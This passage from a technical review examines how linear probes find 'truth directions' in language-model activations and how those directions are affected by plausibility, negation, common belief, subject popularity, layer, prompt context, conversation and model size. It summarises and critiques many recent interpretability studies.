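|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

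A truth probe that has been shown not to track probability may still track plausibility. The study did not compare its directions with a truth direction, so how much they overlap is unknown.

Many false statements in the standard datasets are also absurd, which makes the overlap between truth and plausibility hard to measure. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", from Azaria and Mitchell's true-false dataset. A probe could reject this statement with little information about zebras. To make harder falsehoods, they filled each template with every wrong value in the dataset and favoured the resulting statements with low perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if choosing among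 20 equally likely tokens.

With Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, the earlier findings only partly held up, and probes still had trouble with text the models had generated. The new datasets also don't fully remove the correlation with likelihood. Servedio and colleagues kept a fact only if its true version was among the candidates with the lowest perplexity, so the true statements may still be more probable on average.

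### Truth as a rival to logical validity

Truth can also interfere with how a model handles another property, such as logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) defines a plausible conclusion as one that is true in the real world, so it is effectively comparing truth with validity. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a true one.

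The dataset has 1,280 such arguments, and the ten models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed the validity direction as the mass-mean direction from arguments the model classified as invalid to those it classified as valid, at the last token before its answer. They computed the plausibility direction the same way, using the model's answers about whether the conclusions were true. Both directions therefore reflect the model's answers rather than the correct labels.

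They compared the directions only in layers where adding or subtracting them reversed more than three-quarters of the model's answers. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. For two control concepts (whether a request is harmless, and which of two terms is broader), the similarity with the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. The models' errors follow the same pattern.

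| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| valid | false | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| invalid | true | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| invalid | false | 98.0% | 97.1% |

The content effect is the average loss of accuracy when truth and validity disagree. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it is the average of 100.0 − 60.9 and 98.0 − 67.5, or about 35 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, it is 21 points. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger (p = 0.017).

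The overlap can't be the only cause of the errors, though. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the content effect fell to about 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1 point in Qwen3-14B, but across all the models the similarity of the directions did not change significantly. Some of the overlap may also arise because "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers and the activations come from just before the model answers. The controls have less obvious yes and no answers, so they may not rule this out.

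### What rewording does to separability

If a model's representation of truth depends on familiar wording, it should weaken in text to which the model assigns low probability. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to that of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They fitted new probes on each altered version, so a lower AUROC means that true and false statements have become harder to separate, not just that a probe fitted to the original wording no longer works.

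In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes at the final token and their best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but the AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for small neural networks. Asking the model directly was more fragile, with a slope of −0.64. Across models, slopes for the neural networks ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't be steeper than −1, so the figures are more useful for ranking than for judging the size of the effect.

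The decline was steeper on the MMLU exam questions that the model answered correctly, with a neural-network slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions, so ignorance doesn't explain it. Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations rely on superficial resemblance to the training data.

That conclusion fits some kinds of rewording better than others. A typo in a city's name may keep the model from identifying the city, which removes the fact as well as the familiar wording. The Yoda sentences are better evidence because their words stay intact, and the AUROC still fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered the AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so something other than unfamiliar text must be responsible, possibly errors by the translation program. Negation did not harm the neural-network probes. This agrees with the two-direction account, in which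 true and false negated statements separate along their own axis, which a refitted probe can find.

Models did not represent truth more robustly for familiar topics. True and false statements became much less separable for American history, which has low perplexity, but stayed largely separable for electrical engineering, which has high perplexity. Likelihood seems to affect how easily truth can be read from a model's representation of a sentence, but it doesn't determine which facts the model represents robustly.

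### Relabelling fiction and nonsense as true

Another way to test a truth boundary is to change the labels but not the statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2025) built a probe with three classes (true, false and neither) and found that 16 models represent "neither" by a signal distinct from the other two. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2025) relabelled some "neither" statements as true, refitted the probe and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true.

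Some of the relabelled statements came from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Across 21 models, the median share of truths lost stayed below 2 per cent for city locations, 4 per cent for medical claims and 8 per cent for word definitions. Invented names often led to larger losses than fiction, particularly for medical claims and definitions, but the differences are so small that the order could easily change.

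The models' answers were much less stable. When a prompt opened with 100 statements that used invented names, the models stopped accepting a median of 51 to 53 per cent of the statements about city locations that they had previously accepted. When the 100 opening statements came from fiction, the median was 17 to 27 per cent.

The probes shifted only slightly, which is mild evidence that their boundary is not based on likelihood. Statements with invented names were the least likely by the models' own token probabilities, below even the false statements, so labelling the invented-name statements as true should greatly shift a boundary that depends on likelihood. But the measure is lenient because it does not count the falsehoods a probe accepts. Real truths were labelled "true" in every version, and a refitted probe could keep accepting them while also accepting many falsehoods.

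Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure stability without relabelling. They take a statement the model believes, put another statement that it doesn't reject in front ("Given x, P."), and check whether the probe's truth score stays above a threshold. For a typical model among the 12 they tested, the score stayed above the threshold after an average of 88 per cent of such additions for city locations, 74 per cent for word definitions and 71 per cent for medical claims. A statement's score on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so statements with equal truth scores can differ considerably in stability.

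### Common belief

Negated statements separate truth from likelihood but not from common belief, which matches truth on nearly every statement in these datasets. This is hard to avoid, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), because researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to get reliable labels, and on such claims truth coincides with what most Westerners believe, what scientists accept and what anyone can check online. Even if 2 per cent of the statements in a dataset were common misconceptions, a perfect detector of common belief would still label 98 per cent of them correctly.

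To tell the two apart, a researcher needs statements from all four cells of a table like this one.

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | The Earth is closer to the Sun in January than in July. |
| False | People are either left-brained or right-brained. | Paris is in Japan. |

The arithmetic is the same as for negation. If the directions for truth and common belief are at right angles, a mass-mean probe fitted on the two Paris statements ranks the other two correctly only if the truth direction is longer. The test would therefore show directly which direction is more prominent.

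Very few studies come close to testing, on activations, whether a direction tracks truth or common belief. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis found without labels did worse on TruthfulQA, which contains many misconceptions, than on CounterFact. But the two datasets also differ in form and difficulty, so common belief may not be the reason.

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) uses real misconceptions, including the left-brain claim above and the idea that handwriting reveals personality. People were more likely than the models to accept these myths. Models evidently do not just repeat the majority view, perhaps because their training text includes refutations as well as myths. However, this result is about models' answers and does not show which direction is prominent inside them.

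What a model has learned can also differ from both truth and common belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) fitted probes on ordinary true-false datasets and applied them to the models' own answers. It argues that such probes detect what the model believes, and found that their scores helped predict whether a model would retract an answer. The four-cell test would therefore need a separate check of which misconceptions the model has absorbed.

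### Popularity

The popularity of a subject is easier to control for. In the cities dataset, every city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, and Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each was the right answer. A famous name alone therefore does not predict whether a statement is true. This balance is missing when the labels record whether a model's own answers are right, because models answer more accurately about well-known subjects.

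In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B on 12,293 fill-in questions, of which it answered 3,506 correctly. They sorted its errors by blocking attention to the subject's name and recording how much the model's prediction changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer. One such error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name in texts. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

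A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, is closely related to how the answers divide among these groups. For the least popular subjects, 5 per cent of the answers were right and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. For the most popular, 52 per cent were right, 34 per cent were unassociated errors and 14 per cent associated errors. The next table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from each kind of error, using a probe on the final token at the last layer.

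| Detector | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probe on activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

On unassociated errors, page views alone score within 0.06 to 0.08 of the probe, without any access to the model. A probe that scores above 0.9 on a model's answers may therefore mostly be detecting whether the model knows the subject. On associated errors, where popularity and probability don't help, the probe does only modestly better than chance.

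Cheang and colleagues infer that internal states reflect the recall of knowledge more than truth. Their evidence is strong for the correctness of answers but weaker for the truth direction in supplied statements, because a model that has learned to connect Obama with Chicago may represent the false answer as true. Even the score of 0.69 may partly result from how they chose the groups. Every associated error depends on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, so a probe could detect that difference instead of truth.

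## How prominence changes with layer, context and instructions

Most of the rankings so far describe one layer and one way of presenting the statement. Using another layer or adding a few words to the prompt can change which feature is most prominent. Poulis and colleagues studied this by fitting a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Their figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the final token.

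### From one truth direction to the other

Probes fitted on affirmative statements about cities are accurate on such statements from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they rank false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, they rank both kinds correctly. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P and how much along the general direction t_G. The last column gives the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes, calculated by treating these shares as proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G.

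| Layer (of 32) | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | decaying | larger than t_P's | positive |

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of cities and neg_cities. The two datasets separated along opposite directions in early layers, roughly perpendicular directions by layer 12 of 40, and the same direction in later layers. The formula gives cosines of −1, 0 and +1 for these three stages. The older evidence is only visual, but both generations of Llama models pass through the same stages, with the crossover about a third of the way up. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the cosine was still −0.415 halfway up, at layer 14 of 28.

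If these shares carry over to pair differences, a label-free search on mixed affirmative and negated pairs would return t_P at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and t_G at layer 16. At layer 12 the two are about equally long, so the search would return a mixture of them that depends on small chance variations in the sample.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes capture surface features such as polarity, and that the model has not yet computed truth. The second claim is more convincing than the first. Wording alone does not predict truth in the cities dataset, so a model whose activations separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" at layer 4 has already connected the city with its country. The activations at that layer do not yet seem to reflect the effect of "not".

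The probe directions also change with depth. For simple facts, early-layer probes point in different directions from late-layer ones, while late-layer probes resemble one another. Late-layer probes resemble one another less for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks.

### Statements that require computation

Truth becomes readable in later layers when the model has to compute it. Probes for single facts, negated facts, joined facts and counting over two cities are almost perfect by the early to middle layers. For sums with one operation, the AUROC is only about 0.65 at layer 12, and true and false sums separate clearly only in much later layers. Truth also becomes readable late for statements that involve counting over five or six cities.

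The two-city task requires little counting. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true if both cities are in France, so looking up each city is enough. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 to slightly above 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from counting than from the length of the list.

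At layer 25, a probe fitted on the two-city task scored only 0.57 on five-city counting, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on five-city counting itself. A probe fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues argue that the counting result can't be due to a lack of ability, since a linear probe can read the truth of five-city statements. But 0.82 is well short of perfect, and they did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions. A model that counts only roughly might produce the same result, with the five-city probe detecting whether the number is about right. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that the statements get longer as these tasks get harder.

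Transfer from simple arithmetic to facts was much better. At the same layer, a probe fitted on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. Sums and cities share neither topic nor format, so this is good evidence of a shared direction in the later layers, although the transfer seems to depend on the model finding the tasks easy.

### What attention and feed-forward blocks contribute

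Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Because both outputs are added, one can apply the same measurement to each part. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* did this at the full stop for CounterFact pairs, at the layer of each model where the leading direction of the pair differences best separated true from false. That layer was 36 to 63 per cent of the way up, depending on the model. The table gives the AUROC of the leading direction in five of the 14 models.

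| Model | Best layer | Whole residual stream | Attention's addition | Feed-forward addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 of 28 | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 of 28 | 0.787 | 0.887 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 12 of 26 | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 9 of 16 | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 |
| Granite-3B | 20 of 32 | 0.684 | 0.822 | 0.685 |

The output that attention adds to the residual stream scored highest in all 14 models. This makes sense at a full stop, where any information about the statement has to come from earlier tokens. Attention's output also scored higher than the whole residual stream, which includes it along with everything earlier layers added. Some of that earlier material presumably makes the leading direction less aligned with truth.

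In 13 of the 14 models, the feed-forward block's addition appeared to reverse, pointing towards "true" at the best layer and towards "false" one layer later. In Phi-2, it pointed towards "false" at both. When the study fitted the axis at other layers as a control, the reversal moved with it, so it is not specific to the layer after the peak. In the ordinary models, it came one layer after the fit wherever there was a clear axis to measure. The reversal is partly circular, because an axis fitted on a layer's output already includes what the feed-forward block has just added and so tilts towards it. With an axis fitted just before the block's addition, the block usually opposed the axis in its own layer too, while attention reinforced it. Granite-3B, which routes each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks, was an exception at its best layer.

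Truth becomes much less prominent after the peak. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC of the leading direction fell from 0.691 to 0.551 within three layers, but rose to 0.744 when the study switched off the feed-forward blocks in those layers. Switching them off raised the score in all nine models tested this way. Little of the drop seems to come from the blocks directly counteracting truth. Deleting only the part of a block's output that lay along the truth axis improved the AUROC in 17 of 18 trials across six models, but by just 0.014 on average. The blocks may lower truth's prominence more by adding other features that outrank it, but the study did not test this. Some of their output at right angles to the axis is useful, because removing it in three models made truth harder to read in later layers.

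### Asking whether the statement is correct

In the experiments so far, the models read statements without being asked to judge them. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the final colon. For the three simplest factual tasks, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question, with cosines near zero. The probes trained without the question also failed on the new activations at some layers, which is useful additional evidence because low cosines can be misleading. Other wordings, such as asking whether the statement is true or false, gave directions close to those found with the first question.

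The question nevertheless improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes fitted on one-operation sums, and to 0.96 for probes fitted on two operations, which had transferred poorly without it. In the Gemma models, transfer from counting to simple facts improved most clearly. Harder tasks did not benefit in the same way, and transfer to counting stayed low in all four models.

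Four control prompts help to show which part of the prompt matters.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the directions | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| full stop instead of the final colon | hardly any | not reported |
| question kept, "Answer:" left out | close to those found without a question | not reported |
| question replaced by "Green table running bright." | a shift, but a smaller one | like no question |
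| question replaced by "Read the following sentence." | a shift, but a smaller one | like no question |

So most of the change in direction requires the word "Answer", and the better transfer requires a question about correctness. One explanation is that by the end of the prompt the model is computing its answer, and that it represents a coming "yes" in much the same way whether the statement is about a sum or a city. The probe would then be detecting the model's answer more than a property of the statement.

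*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some indirect support for a separate stage of this kind. Several base models did poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could read the truth from their activations almost perfectly. Assistant training corrected the answers. By the middle of the network, the correction was present in the activations at tokens after the statement, but not at the tokens of the statement itself.

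### Premises and background text

A statement's position along a truth direction also depends on what comes before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used statements about pictures that the model could not see, such as "The children are wet", which follows from the premise "Four children are playing in some water." They trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B's layer 13 activations at the full stop, using statements without premises, and then tested it with premises added. On average, the probe gave a probability of 0.67 to statements that the premise supported and 0.32 to those it contradicted.

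The probe also responds to irrelevant premises. Premises made of random letters moved its output 0.91 times as far as the real premise did, and premises about an unrelated picture moved it 1.13 times as far. Both figures average per-statement ratios, so statements for which the real premise had little effect can inflate them, though Schouten and colleagues trimmed the extremes. Fitting the probe with premises present gave a different direction and reduced the two ratios to 0.38 and 0.48 (layer 26).

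They also looked for a layer at which the model might represent a statement's truth independently of the context. On school science questions, they found no such layer in Llama-2-7B, because premises changed the probe's output at every layer where the probe did better than chance.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between "truth vectors" with and without background text at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers, began to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, they were closest between layers 20 and 25. In later layers, the angle stayed about the same or grew again, notably when the background text contradicted what the model had learned. Adding background text also tended to lengthen the vector, most in the middle layers. In the last layer of the Llama model,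 the average ratio of the squared length with background text to the squared length without it was between 1.01 and 1.34, depending on the dataset.

However, these results are probably not about truth. The study told the model to support or refute each statement, took the activation just before the model began to write, and subtracted the activation for the false completion from the one for the true completion. This difference is "support" minus "refute" if the statement is true, and the reverse if it is false. Swapping a statement's truth label therefore flips the sign of both its vectors, the one with context and the one without, so the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths stay the same. The study measured how context changes the representation of the side the model has been told to take.

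### Conversations that reverse the direction

Whole conversations can have stronger effects than single premises. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". A probe fitted without any earlier conversation cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer. The separation shrank after this instruction and reversed over the next two exchanges, which contained examples of wrong answers. The model's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent.

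That probe had evidently learned something like "the answer that fits this conversation", which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual truth, to the training data to find a direction that the instruction would not reverse. This direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic under discussion.

| Questions | Conversation | Model's accuracy before | Model's accuracy after | Improved direction |
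|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | either of the two below | 99.0% | 95.0% | roughly unchanged |
| whether the model is conscious | about its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | reversed |
| chakras | the model claims spiritual powers | 77.8% | 0% | reversed |

The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (a question about subjective experiences) is open to dispute, so the chakras result is more useful. For both conversations, Lampinen and colleagues replayed existing scripts that Gemma had not produced. A conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect.

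They interpret the changes as role play, in which the representation adapts to the part the model is playing without any lasting change in what it has learned. The switching between speakers fits this interpretation well. The changes also affect label-free methods such as CCS. CCS directions usually labelled the questions better than chance without a conversation, but usually did worse than chance on the relevant questions after a long one.

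### What a single layer can hide

Studies that report a single layer usually choose it by criteria that are unreliable. One criterion is high accuracy on affirmative facts, but layers 5 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both meet it, although a probe from layer 5 would get negated facts backwards. Another common criterion is the ratio of the variance between the true and false groups to the variance within them, which is itself a measure of prominence. Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio at every layer and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks. Choosing the layer where it is highest for cities therefore biases a comparison of prominence between cities and arithmetic in favour of cities.

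Experiments that change activations can also mislead if they test only one layer. Laubrock swapped activations between two versions of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, to see why the versions differed in judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Swapping the activations over the text at layer 16 had no effect, which suggested that these activations played no part. But when Laubrock tested 12 layers, the activations over the text between layers 2 and 12 accounted for 22 to 46 per cent of the difference.

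A claim about where truth ranks should therefore come with a curve over layers, measured separately on affirmative and negated statements. If a study has to use one layer, it should choose it using data held out from the final test. Even for a label-free method, this choice requires some labelled examples, because neither the variance nor the CCS loss shows whether t_P or t_G is more prominent. A curve over layers can show the effect of a conversation only if the prompts include one. In Gemma 3 27B, the reversal was present as soon as truth became readable, about a third of the way through the layers, and persisted through the later ones.

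## How prominence changes with model size and training

In the Llama models, truth axes that are opposite in early layers merge into a shared one in later layers, and a similar change occurs between small models and large ones. Marks and Tegmark plotted the larger_than and smaller_than datasets together along their top two principal components for three sizes of LLaMA-2. Statements clustered by surface details in the 7B model, separated by truth along opposite directions for the two datasets in the 13B model, and separated by truth along the same direction in the 70B model.

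Probes also transferred better in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B model, with higher average accuracy over the test datasets. The near-perfect transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations occurred in the two larger models.

The plot makes the change at 70B look more complete than it was. In the 70B model, a mass-mean probe fitted on larger_than alone still classified only 55 per cent of smaller_than correctly, which is close to guessing. This suggests that the reversing feature was still about as strong as the general one, although a shift between the datasets could also have held accuracy down. Marks and Tegmark also found that mass-mean probes fitted on cities and neg_cities together did poorly in the 70B model, which they couldn't explain.

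### Knowledge, generality or variance

A larger model may encode more facts, represent a more general concept of truth, or have more variance along a general concept that small models also represent. These explanations predict different results for labelled probes.

| What grows with size | Probe fitted and tested on one dataset | Probe fitted on a dataset and its opposite | t_G's share of the variance of t_G and t_P |
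|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge of the facts | improves | improves | need not change |
| generality of the concept | already good | improves from near chance | rises from about zero |
| relative variance of the general direction | already good | already good | rises |

Marks and Tegmark favour the generality explanation, and suggest that models develop more abstract concepts as they grow. But a general direction can exist in a very small model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_G ranked negated facts very accurately even though t_P was more prominent. The variance explanation is enough for a model like this one. Knowledge is the least likely explanation of the LLaMA-2 plots, since comparing two numbers takes little factual knowledge, but knowledge matters for harder facts.

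Bao and colleagues compared variance more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance peaked clearly at layer 12. In Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for the Spanish translations and stayed low for the other topics, so they conclude that this model represents truth separately for each topic. However, Schouten and Bloem's single directions classified nearly all cities pairs correctly in the same model, so truth on other topics seems to have been present in Llama-2-7B but not prominent. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference must come mostly from how their developers designed and trained them.

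### Parameter count and facts known

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* allows a finer comparison of its 14 small models because it also measured each model's know-rate (the share of 200 facts that it can produce). The next table covers the families with more than one model.

| Quantity | Follows parameter count within a family? | Follows facts known within a family? |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the labelled probe | yes, in Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Granite | yes, except for a near-tie in Gemma |
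| AUROC of the label-free axis | yes, in the same three | yes, except in Gemma |
| number of fact categories (of 33) with a readable truth axis | rises or stays level | rises or stays level, except in Gemma |
| gap between probe and axis | no | no |
| relative depth of the best layer | no | no |
| AUROC regained by switching off feed-forward blocks after the best layer | falls in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, rises in Granite | the same |

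Larger models usually know more, so most of these comparisons cannot separate the effects of size and knowledge. The exception is the comparison between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which have the same dimensions. The Coder model produced only 63 facts, compared with 76 for Qwen2.5-3B and 64 for the 1.5B model. Its probe and axis scores are also within 0.01 of the 1.5B model's, while those of Qwen2.5-3B are 0.03 to 0.04 higher. This suggests that knowledge matters more than parameter count, although the differences are not much larger than the study's sampling error of 0.022.

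Across families, neither quantity predicts much. Phi-2 produced 75 facts, but its probe scored 0.759, slightly below the probe for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which produced 55. Contrary to the study's claim, the number of readable categories does not order the models by how much they know, at least by the study's own know-rates, which are only roughly comparable across families. OLMo-2-1B produced 66 facts and has 13 readable categories, while the smaller Granite model produced 52 and has 17.

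Training can also change prominence without changing separability. TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B share an architecture and are nearly the same size, but TinyLlama's developers trained it from scratch, while Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning a larger model and training the result on larger models' predictions. The labelled probe scored 0.831 in both. The label-free axis scored 0.748 in TinyLlama and 0.690 in Llama-3.2-1B, so truth lay closer to the leading direction in TinyLlama, which produced fewer facts.

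### Up to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 20 base (purely pretrained) models, including the largest in this comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, and the newest, from families such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. For the truth task, they took facts such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from a large database and made each false version by substituting an answer that is true of someone else. Their main probe uses every layer and every token.

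They report error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error in Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the error by about 0.86. Other families also follow such a curve, but with different slopes.

| Family | Models tested | Error after doubling the size |
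|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | four, 0.8B to 9B | × 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | four, E2B to 31B | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | seven, 0.5B to 72B | × 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | two, 7B and 32B | × 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | three, 3B to 14B | × 0.93 |

A curve of this kind can be fitted to any two points, so the two OLMo-3 points cannot test the law. The variation in slope shows that parameter count alone does not determine how readable truth is.

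Wu and Wei also measured how many labels a probe needs, which is closer to a measure of prominence. As labels are added, the probe's error falls from 0.5 towards the lowest error for that model. Getting halfway there took 8,200 labels in the 0.5B model and 240 in the 72B model. At those points, the fitted curves give AUROCs of about 0.66 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one. The large model needed fewer labels even though its activations have more dimensions, which by itself should make a direction harder to estimate.

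Even so, both trends could be partly due to differences in what the models know. Many of these facts are obscure, and a fact that the model never learned acts like a wrong label, which raises the lowest possible error and makes the direction harder to find. Separating the explanations would require refitting the curves using only facts that every model in a family can produce.

The effect of size is less consistent for detecting whether an answer is right. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector of wrong answers on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC rose with size on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, but stayed about the same on the simpler WebQuestions. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) chose among answers using selected parts of the feed-forward blocks. Accuracy rose from 70.3 per cent in Gemma-2-2B-it to 78.4 per cent in the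 9B version, and from 66.0 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat to 70.2 per cent in the 13B version.

Greater size doesn't guarantee a high rank either, since Ying and colleagues found truth outside the directions of greatest variance in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to label statements as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a truth direction arises anyway because true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat.

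Their artificial data reduce this to four tokens: a subject, its answer, a second subject and its answer. Each subject has one correct answer. With probability ρ both answers in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a network has memorised every correct answer and has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first answer, it can do no better than give the memorised answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the alternatives. If it checks the first answer, it can be certain when that answer was correct and spread its prediction evenly when it was not. With many possible answers, checking reduces the average loss by

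H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The entropy of the label "true or false" is 1 bit per sequence when half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Tracking truth therefore helps a model predict mostly accurate text, but only slightly.

As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues use labels for about 71,000 event mentions in 2,913 news articles. Two mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is indirect support at best, because the label means that the article presents an event as not having happened, not that the article makes a false statement.

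### How one layer can compute it

In the simplest version of their model, attention averages over the tokens read so far. For the subject, the layer adds a vector for the memorised answer and subtracts one for the subject itself. For the stated answer, it adds a vector for the subject that answer belongs to and subtracts one for the answer itself. The two contributions cancel if the statement is true. If it is false, all four vectors remain and the activation is longer.

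Suppose each leftover vector has length ½ and the rest of the activation has a squared length of 2. The activation then has a squared length of 2 after a true statement and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 after a false one. Layer normalisation, a standard step, divides the activation by its length. A component that was 1 in both activations, such as the marker for the token's position, becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true and false statements in this model without the normalisation.

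A one-layer network learned in two phases when all its parts were trained, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the answers, and it predicted them with near certainty even after a false first answer. Truth abruptly became linearly readable at around 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network started to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a false first answer. A higher ρ delayed this second phase, and at ρ = 1 it never occurred.

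The order of the phases makes sense because a network can't distinguish a wrong answer from the right one until it has learned the right one. This would also explain why separability rises with the number of facts a model has learned. "True" here means only the most frequent answer for a subject in the training text, so a misconception that most of the text repeats would count as true.

### Checks in pretrained models

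Ravfogel and colleagues trained small ordinary transformers, with up to nine layers, on pairs of CounterFact statements that were either both true or both false. The same two phases appeared. Each network was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the result doesn't explain why a truth direction carries over between topics.

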